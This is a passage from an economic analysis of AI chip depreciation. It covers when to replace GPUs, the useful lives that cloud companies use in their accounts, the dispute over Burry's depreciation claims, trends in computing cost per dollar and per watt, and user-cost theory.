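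This calculation assumes that the new chip rents for $6 an hour, in proportion to its work, with the same 60% utilisation. A 72-GPU rack at $3 million costs about $41,700 per GPU. At Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents a year per dollar of servers, that comes to $10,000 a year per GPU, or $1.14 an hour.

| Per hour, on the same power | Two A100s | One new chip |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.44 | $3.60 |
| Cash cost | $0.80 | $0.80 |
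| Cost of buying the chip | already paid | $1.14 |
| Left for the owner | $0.64 | $1.66 |

The owner should replace the A100s here, even though each still earns $2,800 a year. But the decision depends heavily on the new chip's rent. If it is below about $4.30 an hour, or 3.6 times the A100's rent, the owner does better to keep the old chips. Rajgopal points out that new chips may also need different power equipment, cooling or even buildings, which would raise that threshold.

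Oak Ridge made a similar decision about Titan. Goedecke notes that Titan could have kept running, but the money and maintenance effort did more good on Summit. An A100 might therefore have years of economic life left at a site with spare power but none at one already using all its power. A shortage of computing lengthens the chip's economic life by raising rents, while a shortage of electricity can shorten it.

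### Useful lives in company accounts

Companies choose the useful lives they use in their accounts, subject to audit, and most large cloud companies have lengthened them. Amazon made its first extension, from three years to four, in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Microsoft and Alphabet followed, and theCUBE Research finds that all three had settled on six years by 2023. Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026) describes the later changes at Amazon and Meta and lists Oracle among the companies that lengthened useful lives.

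| Company | Useful life of servers | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5–6 years | From 3 years to 4 in 2020 and later to 6, then back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Extended in early 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Extended by 2023, still 6 in October 2026 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Extended by 2023 |
| Oracle | 5 or 6 years | Extended |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | |
| Lambda | 5 years | |
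| Nebius | 4 years | |

The 2025 figures for the three neoclouds come from theCUBE Research. CoreWeave and Nebius run similar businesses with similar Nvidia chips, but Nebius records 50% more depreciation each year for the same purchase. Its reported profit will be lower than CoreWeave's at first, even if both earn the same rent.

In the same reporting season, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon attributed its change to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Meta's change significantly reduced its depreciation for 2025. Critics cite the contrast as proof that managers can choose the estimate that suits them.

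The hyperscalers also adopted six-year useful lives before most of their AI spending began. theCUBE Research attributes the longer lives to confidence that aging servers would still be useful for tasks such as hosting websites and running routine analysis. AI servers cost more, use scarce power and improve faster, so experience with ordinary servers is a weak guide to how long they will stay useful. The long service of the V100 and A100 is better evidence, though far fewer new chips were arriving each year as those chips aged.

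### Burry's estimate and the replies

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by assuming long useful lives for their chips, and called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He argued that Nvidia replaces its products every two to three years, so the chips should not be depreciated over five or six.

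On $100 billion of new servers, the yearly depreciation charge is $16.7 billion with a six-year life and $33.3 billion with a three-year life, a difference of about $17 billion. A shortfall of $176 billion over three years averages $59 billion a year, which is the difference on about $350 billion of servers.

If three years were the right useful life for servers, Burry's estimate would now look low. The four largest spenders expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If 65% of that goes to servers, depreciation on those servers alone would be understated by nearly $200 billion by the end of 2028. Older servers would offset part of this, because they would already be fully depreciated under a three-year life.

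But an old chip can keep earning after its successor arrives, even with a new product every two or three years. Nvidia argued in a November 2025 memo to analysts that customers use its GPUs for four to six years and that A100s from 2020 were still busy and profitable. A year later, according to Rajgopal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a conference that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips have long lives, but the record of A100s in service is evidence against a three-year limit. It is weaker evidence on whether the right number is four, five or six.

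Cooper, writing for the investor website The Footnotes Analyst, rejects the accusation of fraud. Under both American and international rules, a useful life is the time for which that particular company expects to use the asset, so two companies can honestly give different lives to the same chip. Their charges may also differ less than the lives suggest. Suppose that one company keeps a $40,000 chip for six years until it is worthless, and another sells it after three years for $16,000:

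$40,000 ÷ 6 = $6,667 a year

($40,000 − $16,000) ÷ 3 = $8,000 a year

The second company depreciates its chips over half as many years, but its annual charge is only a fifth higher because it assumes the chips will have resale value. That charge is accurate only if buyers will pay the assumed price for a three-year-old chip.

A company that assumes too long a useful life for its equipment also has to record the loss eventually. When Amazon shortened the useful lives of some of its equipment, it also recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Cooper thinks managers have a reason to choose realistic lives because they would have to explain such losses to investors. That reason seems weak for a manager who expects to leave before the loss appears.

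Cooper worries more about the accounting rules themselves. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, as airlines do with an aircraft and its engines, but American rules do not. Suppose chips worth $70 million last four years and the equipment around them, worth $30 million, lasts ten. Separate charges come to $20.5 million a year while the chips last. A single charge over the weighted average life of 5.8 years comes to $17.2 million a year, so profit looks higher until the chips need replacing.

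The other problem is that a company applies a new useful life only to future years. Suppose the owner of Nandlall's $325,000 server begins with a six-year life and cuts it to four after two years. The owner has charged $54,167 a year, which leaves $216,667 for the last two years. The charge doubles to $108,333 a year, above the $81,250 that a four-year life would have given from the start. Reported profits stay too high for the first two years and are too low for the next two.

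Rajgopal objects to the evidence that both sides use, arguing that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment pays. A company could depreciate its chips sensibly and still earn less on them than its investors could get elsewhere. If rivals keep buying faster chips, it might also have to spend more than its depreciation charge just to keep its place in the market. Outsiders can't test any of this without knowing how many chips of each age a company owns. Rajgopal tried to work out these numbers for Meta from public data, because Meta has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have and doesn't complicate its accounts by renting out computing.

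### Growing fleets and early income

Useful lives would matter much less if spending were steady. A company that spends $100 billion on servers every year eventually has a depreciation charge of $100 billion a year, whether it spreads the cost of each purchase over three years or six. With the longer life, each year's purchases add half as much to the charge, but twice as many years' purchases are being depreciated at once. When spending grows, as Alphabet's has, the charge lags behind it.

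Straight-line depreciation can overstate profit while a company's fleet is growing, even when the useful life is right. The next table shows a company that buys the $30,000 chip from the earlier example. It buys one in the first year, doubles its purchases each year until the fourth, and then stops. One profit column uses the straight-line charge over four years, and the other uses each chip's actual loss of value.

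| Year | Chips bought | Net rent | Profit, straight-line | Profit, actual loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $18,000 | $10,500 | $6,900 |
| 2 | 2 | $48,000 | $25,500 | $15,700 |
| 3 | 4 | $103,000 | $50,500 | $32,300 |
| 4 | 8 | $209,000 | $96,500 | $64,900 |
| 5 | 0 | $130,000 | $25,000 | $19,400 |
| 6 | 0 | $68,000 | −$22,000 | $8,400 |
| 7 | 0 | $24,000 | −$36,000 | $2,400 |
| Total | 15 | $600,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

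Over the four years of growth, straight-line depreciation overstates profit by about 50%. In the fourth year, more than half of the chips are new, and each new chip earns $18,000 against a depreciation charge of only $7,500. After the company stops buying, it reports two years of losses on chips that still bring in cash. The distortion is smaller if rents hold up better than assumed here, as they did for the H100 in early 2026.

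Rajgopal explains that under American rules a company must write equipment down if the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the equipment's book value. The chip in the example would fail this test after one year, when its remaining net rent would be $22,000 and its book value $22,500. But companies usually test assets in groups, so cash from the rest of a profitable business can hide the shortfall on the chips.

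Misjudging a server's useful life also moves profit between years without changing the total. If the owner of the $325,000 server assumes a six-year life but scraps it after four, the accounts show four yearly charges totaling $216,667, then a loss of $108,333. With a four-year life, they show four charges of $81,250. The total is $325,000 in both cases, and the server earns the same rent. The tax bill need not change, because American tax law has its own depreciation schedules.

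Shareholders can still lose money from the mistake. Ornn Compute gives the example of a company with $10 of revenue, $2 of depreciation and a market value of five times its operating profit, or $40. If the depreciation should have been $3, the same multiple gives $35. Someone who paid $40 for the company has overpaid by $5, even if its chips earn as much cash as the company planned.

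## How fast a dollar buys more computing

New chips do much more work for the same money, which is a premise of the case against buying early. Published estimates of the gain range from 8% a year to more than tenfold in one generation, mostly because analysts measure different things.

Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price. When it grows by a given percentage, the cost of a fixed job falls by a smaller one:

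yearly fall in cost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + yearly growth in price-performance)

If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, for example, the same job costs 33% less.

### How analysts measure price-performance

The next table compares the H100 and the GB300 in three ways. The first figure comes from Epoch AI. The tenfold gain, given earlier, comes from Nishball and colleagues and is based on a 70% higher cost of ownership for the GB300. The 19-fold gain applies the same cost to their result for 4-bit numbers.

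| Method | Computing per dollar, GB300 relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, adjusted for number format, and the price of the chip alone | 2.3 times |
| Tokens produced with 8-bit numbers on both chips, and the full cost of ownership | 10 times |
| Tokens produced with 4-bit numbers on the GB300, and the full cost of ownership | 19 times |

Peak speed is what a chip can do when all its arithmetic units are busy. Real speed also depends on memory, software and the links between chips, so the speedup from an upgrade can be larger or smaller than the specifications suggest. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) compared Blackwell chips with Blackwell Ultra, the upgrade that includes the GB300. According to the specifications, Blackwell Ultra is no faster with 8-bit numbers and 1.5 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. In their tests, it was up to 1.5 times as fast with 8-bit numbers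 but only 1.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

The number format matters because halving the bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed but loses some precision. If an old chip is tested with 16-bit numbers and a new one with 4-bit numbers, the format alone accounts for a fourfold gain. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticise "Huang's law", a rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive, for mixing formats in this way. The rule implies nearly double the progress they find. Smaller numbers still save money for customers whose models work well with them, and the H100 has no built-in support for 4-bit numbers.

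Total cost of ownership covers the server, network, building and power as well as the chip, spread over the hours of the chip's life. *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar*, from SemiAnalysis, which also published Nishball's and Patel's work, puts this cost at $1.17 an hour for an H100 and $2.31 for a GB300 in July 2026. On those figures, the GB300 costs 97% more to own than the H100, rather than 70% more, which reduces the tenfold gain in the table to 8.6-fold.

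Analysts also have to estimate what buyers pay, since most deals are private. Nishball and colleagues found that a neocloud may pay twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same network switch. But nearly doubling the cost of the network adds only about 10% to the cost of a cluster.

### Chips sold since 2023

Epoch AI's estimate covers 24 chips from six designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the combined speed of all the chips sold by the total that buyers spent on them, so chips that sell more count for more. Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't rate as faster just because it uses a smaller number format.

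By this measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. But growth was uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Sales in the last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (late 2023) | 0.65 | none recorded |
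| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6bn |
| GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5bn |
| GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0bn |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3bn |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6bn |

Some generations improved much more than others. In early 2023 an H100 gave only 27% more peak speed per dollar than an A100, although it was far faster. The H100's price-performance then rose by a quarter in less than three years, helped by inflation and a fall in its price from $30,000 to $26,000.

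The 49% rate depends on the dates Epoch AI chose, because nearly all the growth came from one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. But a longer comparison also gives 49% a year. Epoch AI finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched nine years earlier.

The very high ratios for Google and Amazon aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's, because Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's markup at about four times its costs. If an outside customer paid the same markup on a TPU v6e, the chip's ratio would drop to about 1.5, below the GB200's. Google can get computing much more cheaply than its rivals, but its customers may not get the same savings.

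Epoch AI also assumes one fixed price for each chip except the H100 and H200, so it misses later discounts on the others. Its figures count chips when buyers receive them, which may be well before the chips are used. The figures also end before Rubin.

### Speed, memory and price since 2007

Older estimates show slower growth. In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including many for gaming, and found that price-performance grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it grew 40% a year, doubling every 2.07 years. For the best GPU available each month, it doubled every 2.95 years. The study gave every model equal weight, regardless of how many units sold.

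Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied only Nvidia's data centre GPUs. They fitted trends to the peak speeds, memory, power and release prices of 102 models from 2007 to 2025.

| Feature | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per year, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.4 years | 41% |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.7 years | 31% |
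| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 9% |
| Memory speed | 23% | 3.4 years | 8% |
| Release price | 15% | 5.0 years | |
| Power use | 5% | 15 years | |

Their 41% for 16-bit speed is close to Epoch AI's recent estimate of 45% without the inflation adjustment. The two methods are very different, so this agreement is good evidence that peak arithmetic per dollar grows by 40–50% a year.

Memory speed per dollar grew by only 8% a year, while tokens have become cheaper much faster than that. Decode relies heavily on memory, but if memory speed alone decided its cost, a token would get only about 7% cheaper each year, and new chips would pose little risk to early buyers.

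### Cost per token

SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, measures how many tokens different chips produce when running openly available models. The result depends on how quickly each user receives an answer, because processing many requests together lowers the cost per token but makes each user wait longer.

In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper when each user received 40 tokens a second. At 116 tokens a second, which was close to Hopper's limit, Blackwell produced 65 times as many. The comparison at 40 tokens a second is closer to ordinary use, since a typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1, a large open model, delivered about 35.

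Blackwell racks get around slow memory by splitting a model across more GPUs. DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion weights. If eight GPUs share one copy, each stores and reads about 84 billion. If 32 GPUs share it, each handles only 21 billion, so the same memory speed yields more tokens. However, the GPUs then have to exchange data constantly. A Blackwell rack connects 72 GPUs at 900 billion bytes a second each, while ordinary connections between servers carry 50–100 billion. Hopper servers have fast links among only eight GPUs.

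Small models should gain less from this, because they already fit on a few chips. Very fast service also gains less. At 60 tokens a second per user, a GPU in a GB200 rack produces almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary eight-GPU server, but at 130 it has almost no advantage. At 200 tokens a second on a newer DeepSeek model, the GB200 costs 175% more per token than the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*.

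Extra memory can matter more than extra arithmetic. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, a GB300 delivers up to 2.3 times as many tokens per dollar as a GB200 at medium speeds, despite costing 20% more to own. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and the GB200 has 192, so the GB300 can use a more efficient arrangement that doesn't fit on the GB200. By Epoch AI's peak figures, the GB300's advantage is only 1.3 times.

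### What Rubin adds

The gains Nvidia claims for Rubin are much larger than the trend. In July, the company said Rubin produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, at about a tenth of the GB200's cost per token (Hsiao 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*).

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, explain that the tenfold gain per megawatt came from a CoreWeave test comparing Rubin with 2025 GB200 results. Better software had since made the GB200 much faster, so they repeated the comparison with Blackwell results from July 2026.

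| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per megawatt, relative to GB300 | Tokens per dollar, relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| 200 | about 4 times | 3 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

SemiAnalysis did not verify CoreWeave's Rubin results, but they may understate Rubin's advantage. The rack was a pre-production sample with new software, and the test used short exchanges with an older model. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, need more memory because the text from each step becomes part of the input to the next.

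Nvidia's own tests of agents show much larger gains. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times the output per megawatt of a GB300 and 35 times lower cost per token for coding agents. In November 2026 Nvidia submitted Rubin to MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks with common rules. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times the agent output per watt of the previous generation. The MLPerf result is better evidence than the in-house test, though Nvidia still chose which of its older results to compare. Rubin's advantage on long agent tasks is probably well above the 1.5–3 times in the table.

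Training has improved far less. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra in the same round of MLPerf. But Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's cost of ownership at $3.57 per GPU-hour, against $2.36 for the GB300:

2 ÷ (3.57 ÷ 2.36) = 1.3 times as much training per dollar

In June, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* showed the GB300 training up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, which costs $1.84 an hour to own. Combined with Rubin's speedup over the GB300, this makes Rubin up to 3.2 times as fast as the GB200 for 1.9 times the hourly cost. That is about 1.65 times as much training per dollar in two years, or 28% growth a year. Both speedups are best results, so the average gain across training jobs is probably smaller, although Rubin's software should still improve.

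Nishball and colleagues calculate that a neocloud could rent out a Rubin chip for $4.90 an hour and earn the same return as on a GB300. Per unit of peak speed, that rent would be 60% lower than the GB300's, so a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much peak computing. A buyer who plans around peak speed could therefore expect new chips to cut training costs far more than they do.

### Computing per watt

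Computing per watt, which matters most at sites that cannot get more electricity, has improved faster than computing per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that for the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt grew by 55% a year and memory speed per watt by 19%. These figures use each chip's rated power. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin doubles output per megawatt at ordinary serving speeds, but they counted all the power that a data centre draws, including cooling. A site short of power therefore gains more from Rubin than the saving per token suggests.

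The gain for training is again smaller. According to Nishball and colleagues, each chip's rated power rises from 1,400 watts for the GB300 to 2,300 for Rubin. A chip that is twice as fast but draws 1.64 times the power does only 22% more training per watt. Ibarra and colleagues note that Rubin can use warmer cooling water, which lets purpose-built sites do without chillers, so the gain for a whole data centre could be somewhat larger.

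### Memory and server prices in 2026

The cost of computing has kept falling even though components have become more expensive. In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues reported that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. Factories for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were running at over 90% of capacity. The team estimated that Nvidia paid about $8 per gigabyte in early 2026 for the plug-in memory in its Rubin systems, and that the price could pass $13 by the end of the year.

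Each 72-GPU Rubin rack also needs 576 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the faster kind that sits next to the processor, according to 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. By December 2026, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, so those racks alone needed over half a million stacks a month.

Each new server rack costs much more than the last. At Ibarra and colleagues' hourly rates, a Rubin rack costs about $2.3 million a year to own, compared with $1.2 million for a GB200 rack. The next upgrade, Rubin Ultra, will cost even more, with one estimate at $21 million per rack, including $1.5 million for high-bandwidth memory (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*). But a rack's price is a poor guide to the cost of computing, since later racks can hold more chips and use much more power. Nishball and colleagues find that capital cost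 per watt rises by only 2% from the GB300 to Rubin, from $37.40 to $38.10.

How far costs fall also depends on Nvidia's prices. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia could charge about 40% more for Rubin servers and still find buyers. In the Bank of Italy and Epoch AI figures used earlier, the server accounts for about two thirds of the yearly cost of owning and running a rack. A 40% price rise would therefore add about 27% to that cost for Rubin and nearly eliminate its 1.3-times advantage over the GB300 in training per dollar. Rubin would keep a smaller advantage in inference.

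New chips also take time to change how much computing the average buyer gets per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that Nvidia expected Rubin to make up about 20% of its data centre revenue in the first quarter of shipments, so most of the spending that quarter would still go to older products. At more than 1,000 racks a month, Rubin should soon raise average price-performance, as Blackwell did in 2025.

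### The yearly fall in cost

The next table expresses the main estimates as a yearly fall in the cost of the same work. The inference figure combines Blackwell's 9.7-fold gain over Hopper with Rubin's 1.5-fold gain over the GB200, both at ordinary serving speeds, and spreads them over the four years between the Hopper and Rubin launches.

| Measure | Growth in computing per dollar | Fall in cost |
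|---|---|---|
| Training, GB200 to Rubin, best results | 28% a year | 22% a year |
| Peak 16-bit speed, Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% a year | 29% a year |
| Peak speed, all chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% a year (36–66%) | 33% a year (26–40%) |
| Inference on large models, Hopper to Rubin | 95% a year | 49% a year |

A reasonable range for the fall in the cost of computing is 20–50% a year, and about a third is the best single estimate for a mix of work. The cost of long agent tasks may have fallen faster, by 68% a year if Rubin does ten times as much of this work per dollar as chips from two years earlier.

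Computing that costs $30,000 today would cost about $15,400 in three years if costs fall by 20% a year, $8,900 if they fall by a third, and $3,750 if they halve each year. Rents on existing chips need not fall as fast. Costs also fall in steps. If a new generation arrives every two years, a decline of a third a year becomes a drop of more than half at each launch, so someone who buys just before a launch faces much cheaper competition almost at once.

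## How cheaper new chips affect the rent on old ones

Economists can use theory to calculate how high a chip's early rents must be to make up for their later fall. In a competitive market where everyone predicts the fall in costs correctly, a chip can lose most of its value in three years and still earn its buyer a normal return. Losses and windfalls come from surprises, or from shortages that keep competitors out.

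### The cost of owning a chip for a year

Accountants once used a fixed formula to calculate a machine's depreciation, then added it to other costs to find what the machine's product should sell for. *A General Mathematical Theory of Depreciation* (Hotelling, 1990), first published in 1925, argues that depreciation and the product's price must be calculated together. A machine's value depends on what its output will sell for, and the cost of that output depends on how much value the machine loses.

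Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha (2022), in *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources*, explain that Hotelling defined depreciation as the fall in a machine's economic value and calculated the machine's lifetime instead of assuming one. He built on a 1923 article by James Taylor, who treated a machine's useful life as over once its output cost more per unit than a new machine's would.

The economist Dale Jorgenson later treated the yearly cost of using equipment as a rent that a company pays to itself. Economists now call this rent the user cost. In *Optimal Capital Accumulation and Corporate Investment Behavior* (Jorgenson and Siebert, 1968), it depends on the cost of capital, the rate at which equipment needs replacing, taxes, and the change in the price of new equipment. Reed College's *Investment Notes* derive a simpler version, without taxes, by comparing holding a bond with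 buying a machine and renting it out. For both to earn the same return, the rent must cover the interest the bond would have earned, the wear on the machine, and any fall in its price.

For an AI chip, the formula is:

yearly net rent = p(t) × (r + d + g)

Here p(t) is the cost at time t of new equipment that does the same work as the chip, r is the cost of capital, d is the share of chips that fail each year, and g is the rate at which p(t) falls. Because r, d and g are continuous rates, a g of 0.40 means p(t) falls by 33% over a year, in line with the best single estimate for a mix of AI work.

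The formula assumes free entry, meaning anyone can buy new chips at p(t) and rent them out on the same terms as existing owners. If rents were higher than the formula gives, more people would buy chips and the extra supply would push rents down. If rents were lower, nobody would buy until growing demand or failures of old chips pushed rents back up. An old chip that does half the work of a new one rents for half as much.

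Because d covers only failures, a rate estimated from second-hand prices should not replace it. Those prices already reflect cheaper new chips, so adding g would count the same loss twice. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, avoid this mistake when they apply the formula to AI models. They find that a leading model's share of revenue on a large online marketplace falls by 96% in a year, almost entirely because of newer models. At that rate, a model must earn back its value in about four months. They warn against using a chip's life to spread the cost of developing a model, because the two are separate assets that age at very different speeds.

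### Why an early buyer can break even

Suppose a buyer pays $40,000 for a chip with its share of the server and network, about the same per chip as Nandlall's $325,000 server. The cost of capital is 10%, 1% of chips fail each year, and g is 0.40. Customers rent the chip for 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time. The net rent at the time of purchase must be:

$40,000 × (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.40) = $20,400 a year

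$20,400 ÷ 6,132 = $3.33 an hour, plus running costs

The $20,400 is the annual rate on the first day. Rents keep falling, so the chip brings in about $16,700 during its first year, an average of $2.73 an hour.

The rent falls at rate g, the chance that the chip still works falls at rate d, and the present value of a future dollar falls at rate r. The discounted rent therefore starts at p(0) × (r + d + g) and shrinks at the combined rate r + d + g. Adding up an amount that shrinks at a steady rate gives the starting amount divided by that rate:

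p(0) × (r + d + g) ÷ (r + d + g) = p(0)

The discounted rents add up to the purchase price, so the buyer earns exactly 10% a year on the money invested. This is true for any g that buyers predict correctly.

| Years after purchase | Cost of equivalent new computing | Net rent per hour | Share of price recovered, after a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $3.33 | 0% |
| 1 | $26,800 | $2.23 | 40% |
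| 2 | $18,000 | $1.49 | 64% |
| 3 | $12,000 | $1.00 | 78% |
| 4 | $8,100 | $0.67 | 87% |
| 5 | $5,400 | $0.45 | 92% |
| 6 | $3,600 | $0.30 | 95% |

The second column also shows the value of a chip that still works. That value drops by 70% in three years, but by then the owner has recovered 78% of the price. Someone who waits two years pays $18,000 for the same computing power but starts at a rent of $1.49 an hour, so both buyers earn 10%.

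High early rents mostly make up for the chips' loss of value. Of the $20,400, only $4,000 is a return on the investment. Carpinelli and colleagues expect the same pattern across the whole economy, with data centres bringing in a lot of gross income but much less left after owners pay for frequent replacements.

Faster progress makes the early rent higher:

| Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Net rent per hour at purchase | After 2 years | After 3 years |
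|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.17 | $1.39 | $1.11 |
| 33% | $3.33 | $1.49 | $1.00 |
| 50% | $5.24 | $1.31 | $0.65 |

A steep fall in rents is therefore weak evidence that buyers lost money, unless the early rents were too low to prepare for it.

The building around a chip becomes obsolete more slowly than the chip does. For the Bank of Italy's Blackwell rack, the building, power and cooling equipment cost about $19,000 per GPU, excluding land. At Epoch AI's rate of 13 cents a year per dollar spent, that adds $2,500 per GPU a year, or $0.41 per rented hour. The chip's 51% rate would give $9,800 a year. Some cooling and power equipment becomes obsolete when racks change, so the true figure is probably somewhat above $2,500.

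In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better hardware raises the output of new chips only, while better software raises the output of every installed chip. *GATE* cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halves every 9 to 16 months. If software lets a chip produce twice as many tokens and each token sells for half as much, the chip earns the same as before. Falling token prices therefore overstate how fast old chips lose value. Software gains hurt chip owners only if customers respond by buying less computing.

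### Running costs and the end of a chip's life

New chips cost less to run than old ones for the same work because they use less power, a difference the table leaves out. With it included, an old chip's net rent falls faster than the formula implies and eventually reaches zero.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates running costs from a chip's power use, cooling overhead, electricity prices, and yearly maintenance at 3% of the purchase price. A $40,000 chip that draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, costs about $0.31 an hour to run if electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and cooling adds 30% to power use. The Bank of Italy's figure for a Blackwell rack also comes to about $0.30 an hour per chip.

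At $0.30 for every hour of the year, running costs add $0.43 to each rented hour, for a total rent of $3.76. But suppose the running cost of new computing also falls by a third each year. The old chip's running cost stays the same while its rent drops, so its owner needs a higher rent at the start:

| Running cost per hour | Total rent needed at purchase, per rented hour | Time until rent no longer covers running costs |
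|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $4.50 | 5.9 years |
| $1.07 | $6.71 | 3.7 years |

Nandlall's $1.07 figure includes space. These lifetimes follow from the assumed costs, as in Hotelling's method. A six-year life is plausible where power and upkeep are cheap, but the operator of an expensive site may want to retire the same chip after four years.

Second-hand prices are roughly consistent with this. In March 2026, nearly six years after launch, a used A100 sold for $1,900, 84% below its original price, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026). A steady g of 0.40 would imply a 90% fall.

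### Surprises that cause losses and gains

Suppose a new design or a price cut unexpectedly makes new computing 30% cheaper overnight. The rent on every existing chip falls by 30%, now and in all future years, and so does every chip's value. The owner of a new chip loses the most money because most of the chip's income is still to come.

| Age of chip when the fall happens | Loss of value | Loss as a share of the original price, discounted to purchase |
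|---|---|---|
| New | $12,000 | 30% |
| 1 year | $8,000 | 18% |
| 2 years | $5,400 | 11% |
| 3 years | $3,600 | 6% |

Buyers can allow for a sudden fall without knowing when it will happen. If they think there is a 20% chance each year of a 30% fall, the expected loss is 6% a year, so they need an extra $2,400 a year in rent, or $0.39 an hour. Buyers then break even on average, making a profit if their chips avoid the fall for long enough and a loss otherwise.

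Buyers can also misjudge the steady rate of progress. If they keep expecting costs to fall by 20% a year while costs actually fall by a third, competition will hold rents too low and owners will recover only 65% of the purchase price. Jorgenson and Siebert consider a version of user cost in which companies ignore changes in equipment prices. For the example chip, that would give a net rent of $0.72 an hour, and the owner would recover 22% of the price. Buyers who made this mistake would lose heavily whether they bought early or late.

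Too much capacity can cause losses even if technology improves as expected. If companies build far more than customers want, rents fall below the user cost and can stay there because owners keep running their existing chips. If net rents halve for two years and then return to the expected path, someone who bought a $40,000 chip at the start of the glut loses about $12,800.

Scarcity has the opposite effect. If a shortage keeps a chip's net rent 40% above the expected path throughout its first year, the owner gains about $6,400. Unexpected demand can also support income from an asset that is quickly becoming obsolete. The leading AI models that Zhang and colleagues studied lost nearly all of their share of marketplace revenue in a year. But the typical one still on sale earned only 8% less than before, because the marketplace's total revenue had grown about twelvefold.

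Owners cannot easily insure themselves against these surprises. They could use a futures contract, which sets today's price for a chip to be delivered later. However, *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) points out that new chips arrive every 18 to 24 months, so the chip named in a 12-month contract could be out of date by delivery. The remaining option is a long rental contract, which protects the owner only if the customer can keep paying.

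### Why personal computers lost value

Personal computers became obsolete about as fast as AI chips do now. *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, 2004) compared 3,112 second-hand prices from 1990 to 2001, covering 1,170 models of Compaq and Gateway PCs, with the prices of the same models when new. It estimated how much buyers paid for speed, memory and storage, to separate the falling price of equivalent new PCs from other causes of lost value.

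The average used PC had lost 77% of its original price by the time it was sold. Equivalent new PCs became 32% cheaper each year, almost the same as the estimated rate for AI computing.

| Cause of lost value | Average fall by the time of sale |
|---|---|
| Cheaper equivalent new PCs | 66% |
| Falling behind current technology | 28% |
| Costs and discounts on any resale | 21% |
| Age | 7% |

These falls compound, so they do not add up to 77%. Age mattered very little once the study accounted for technology. Otherwise, ageing alone would have appeared to take 15–25% of a PC's value each year. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* (Doms, Dunn and colleagues, 2004) found that PCs lost about half of their remaining value with each year of use.

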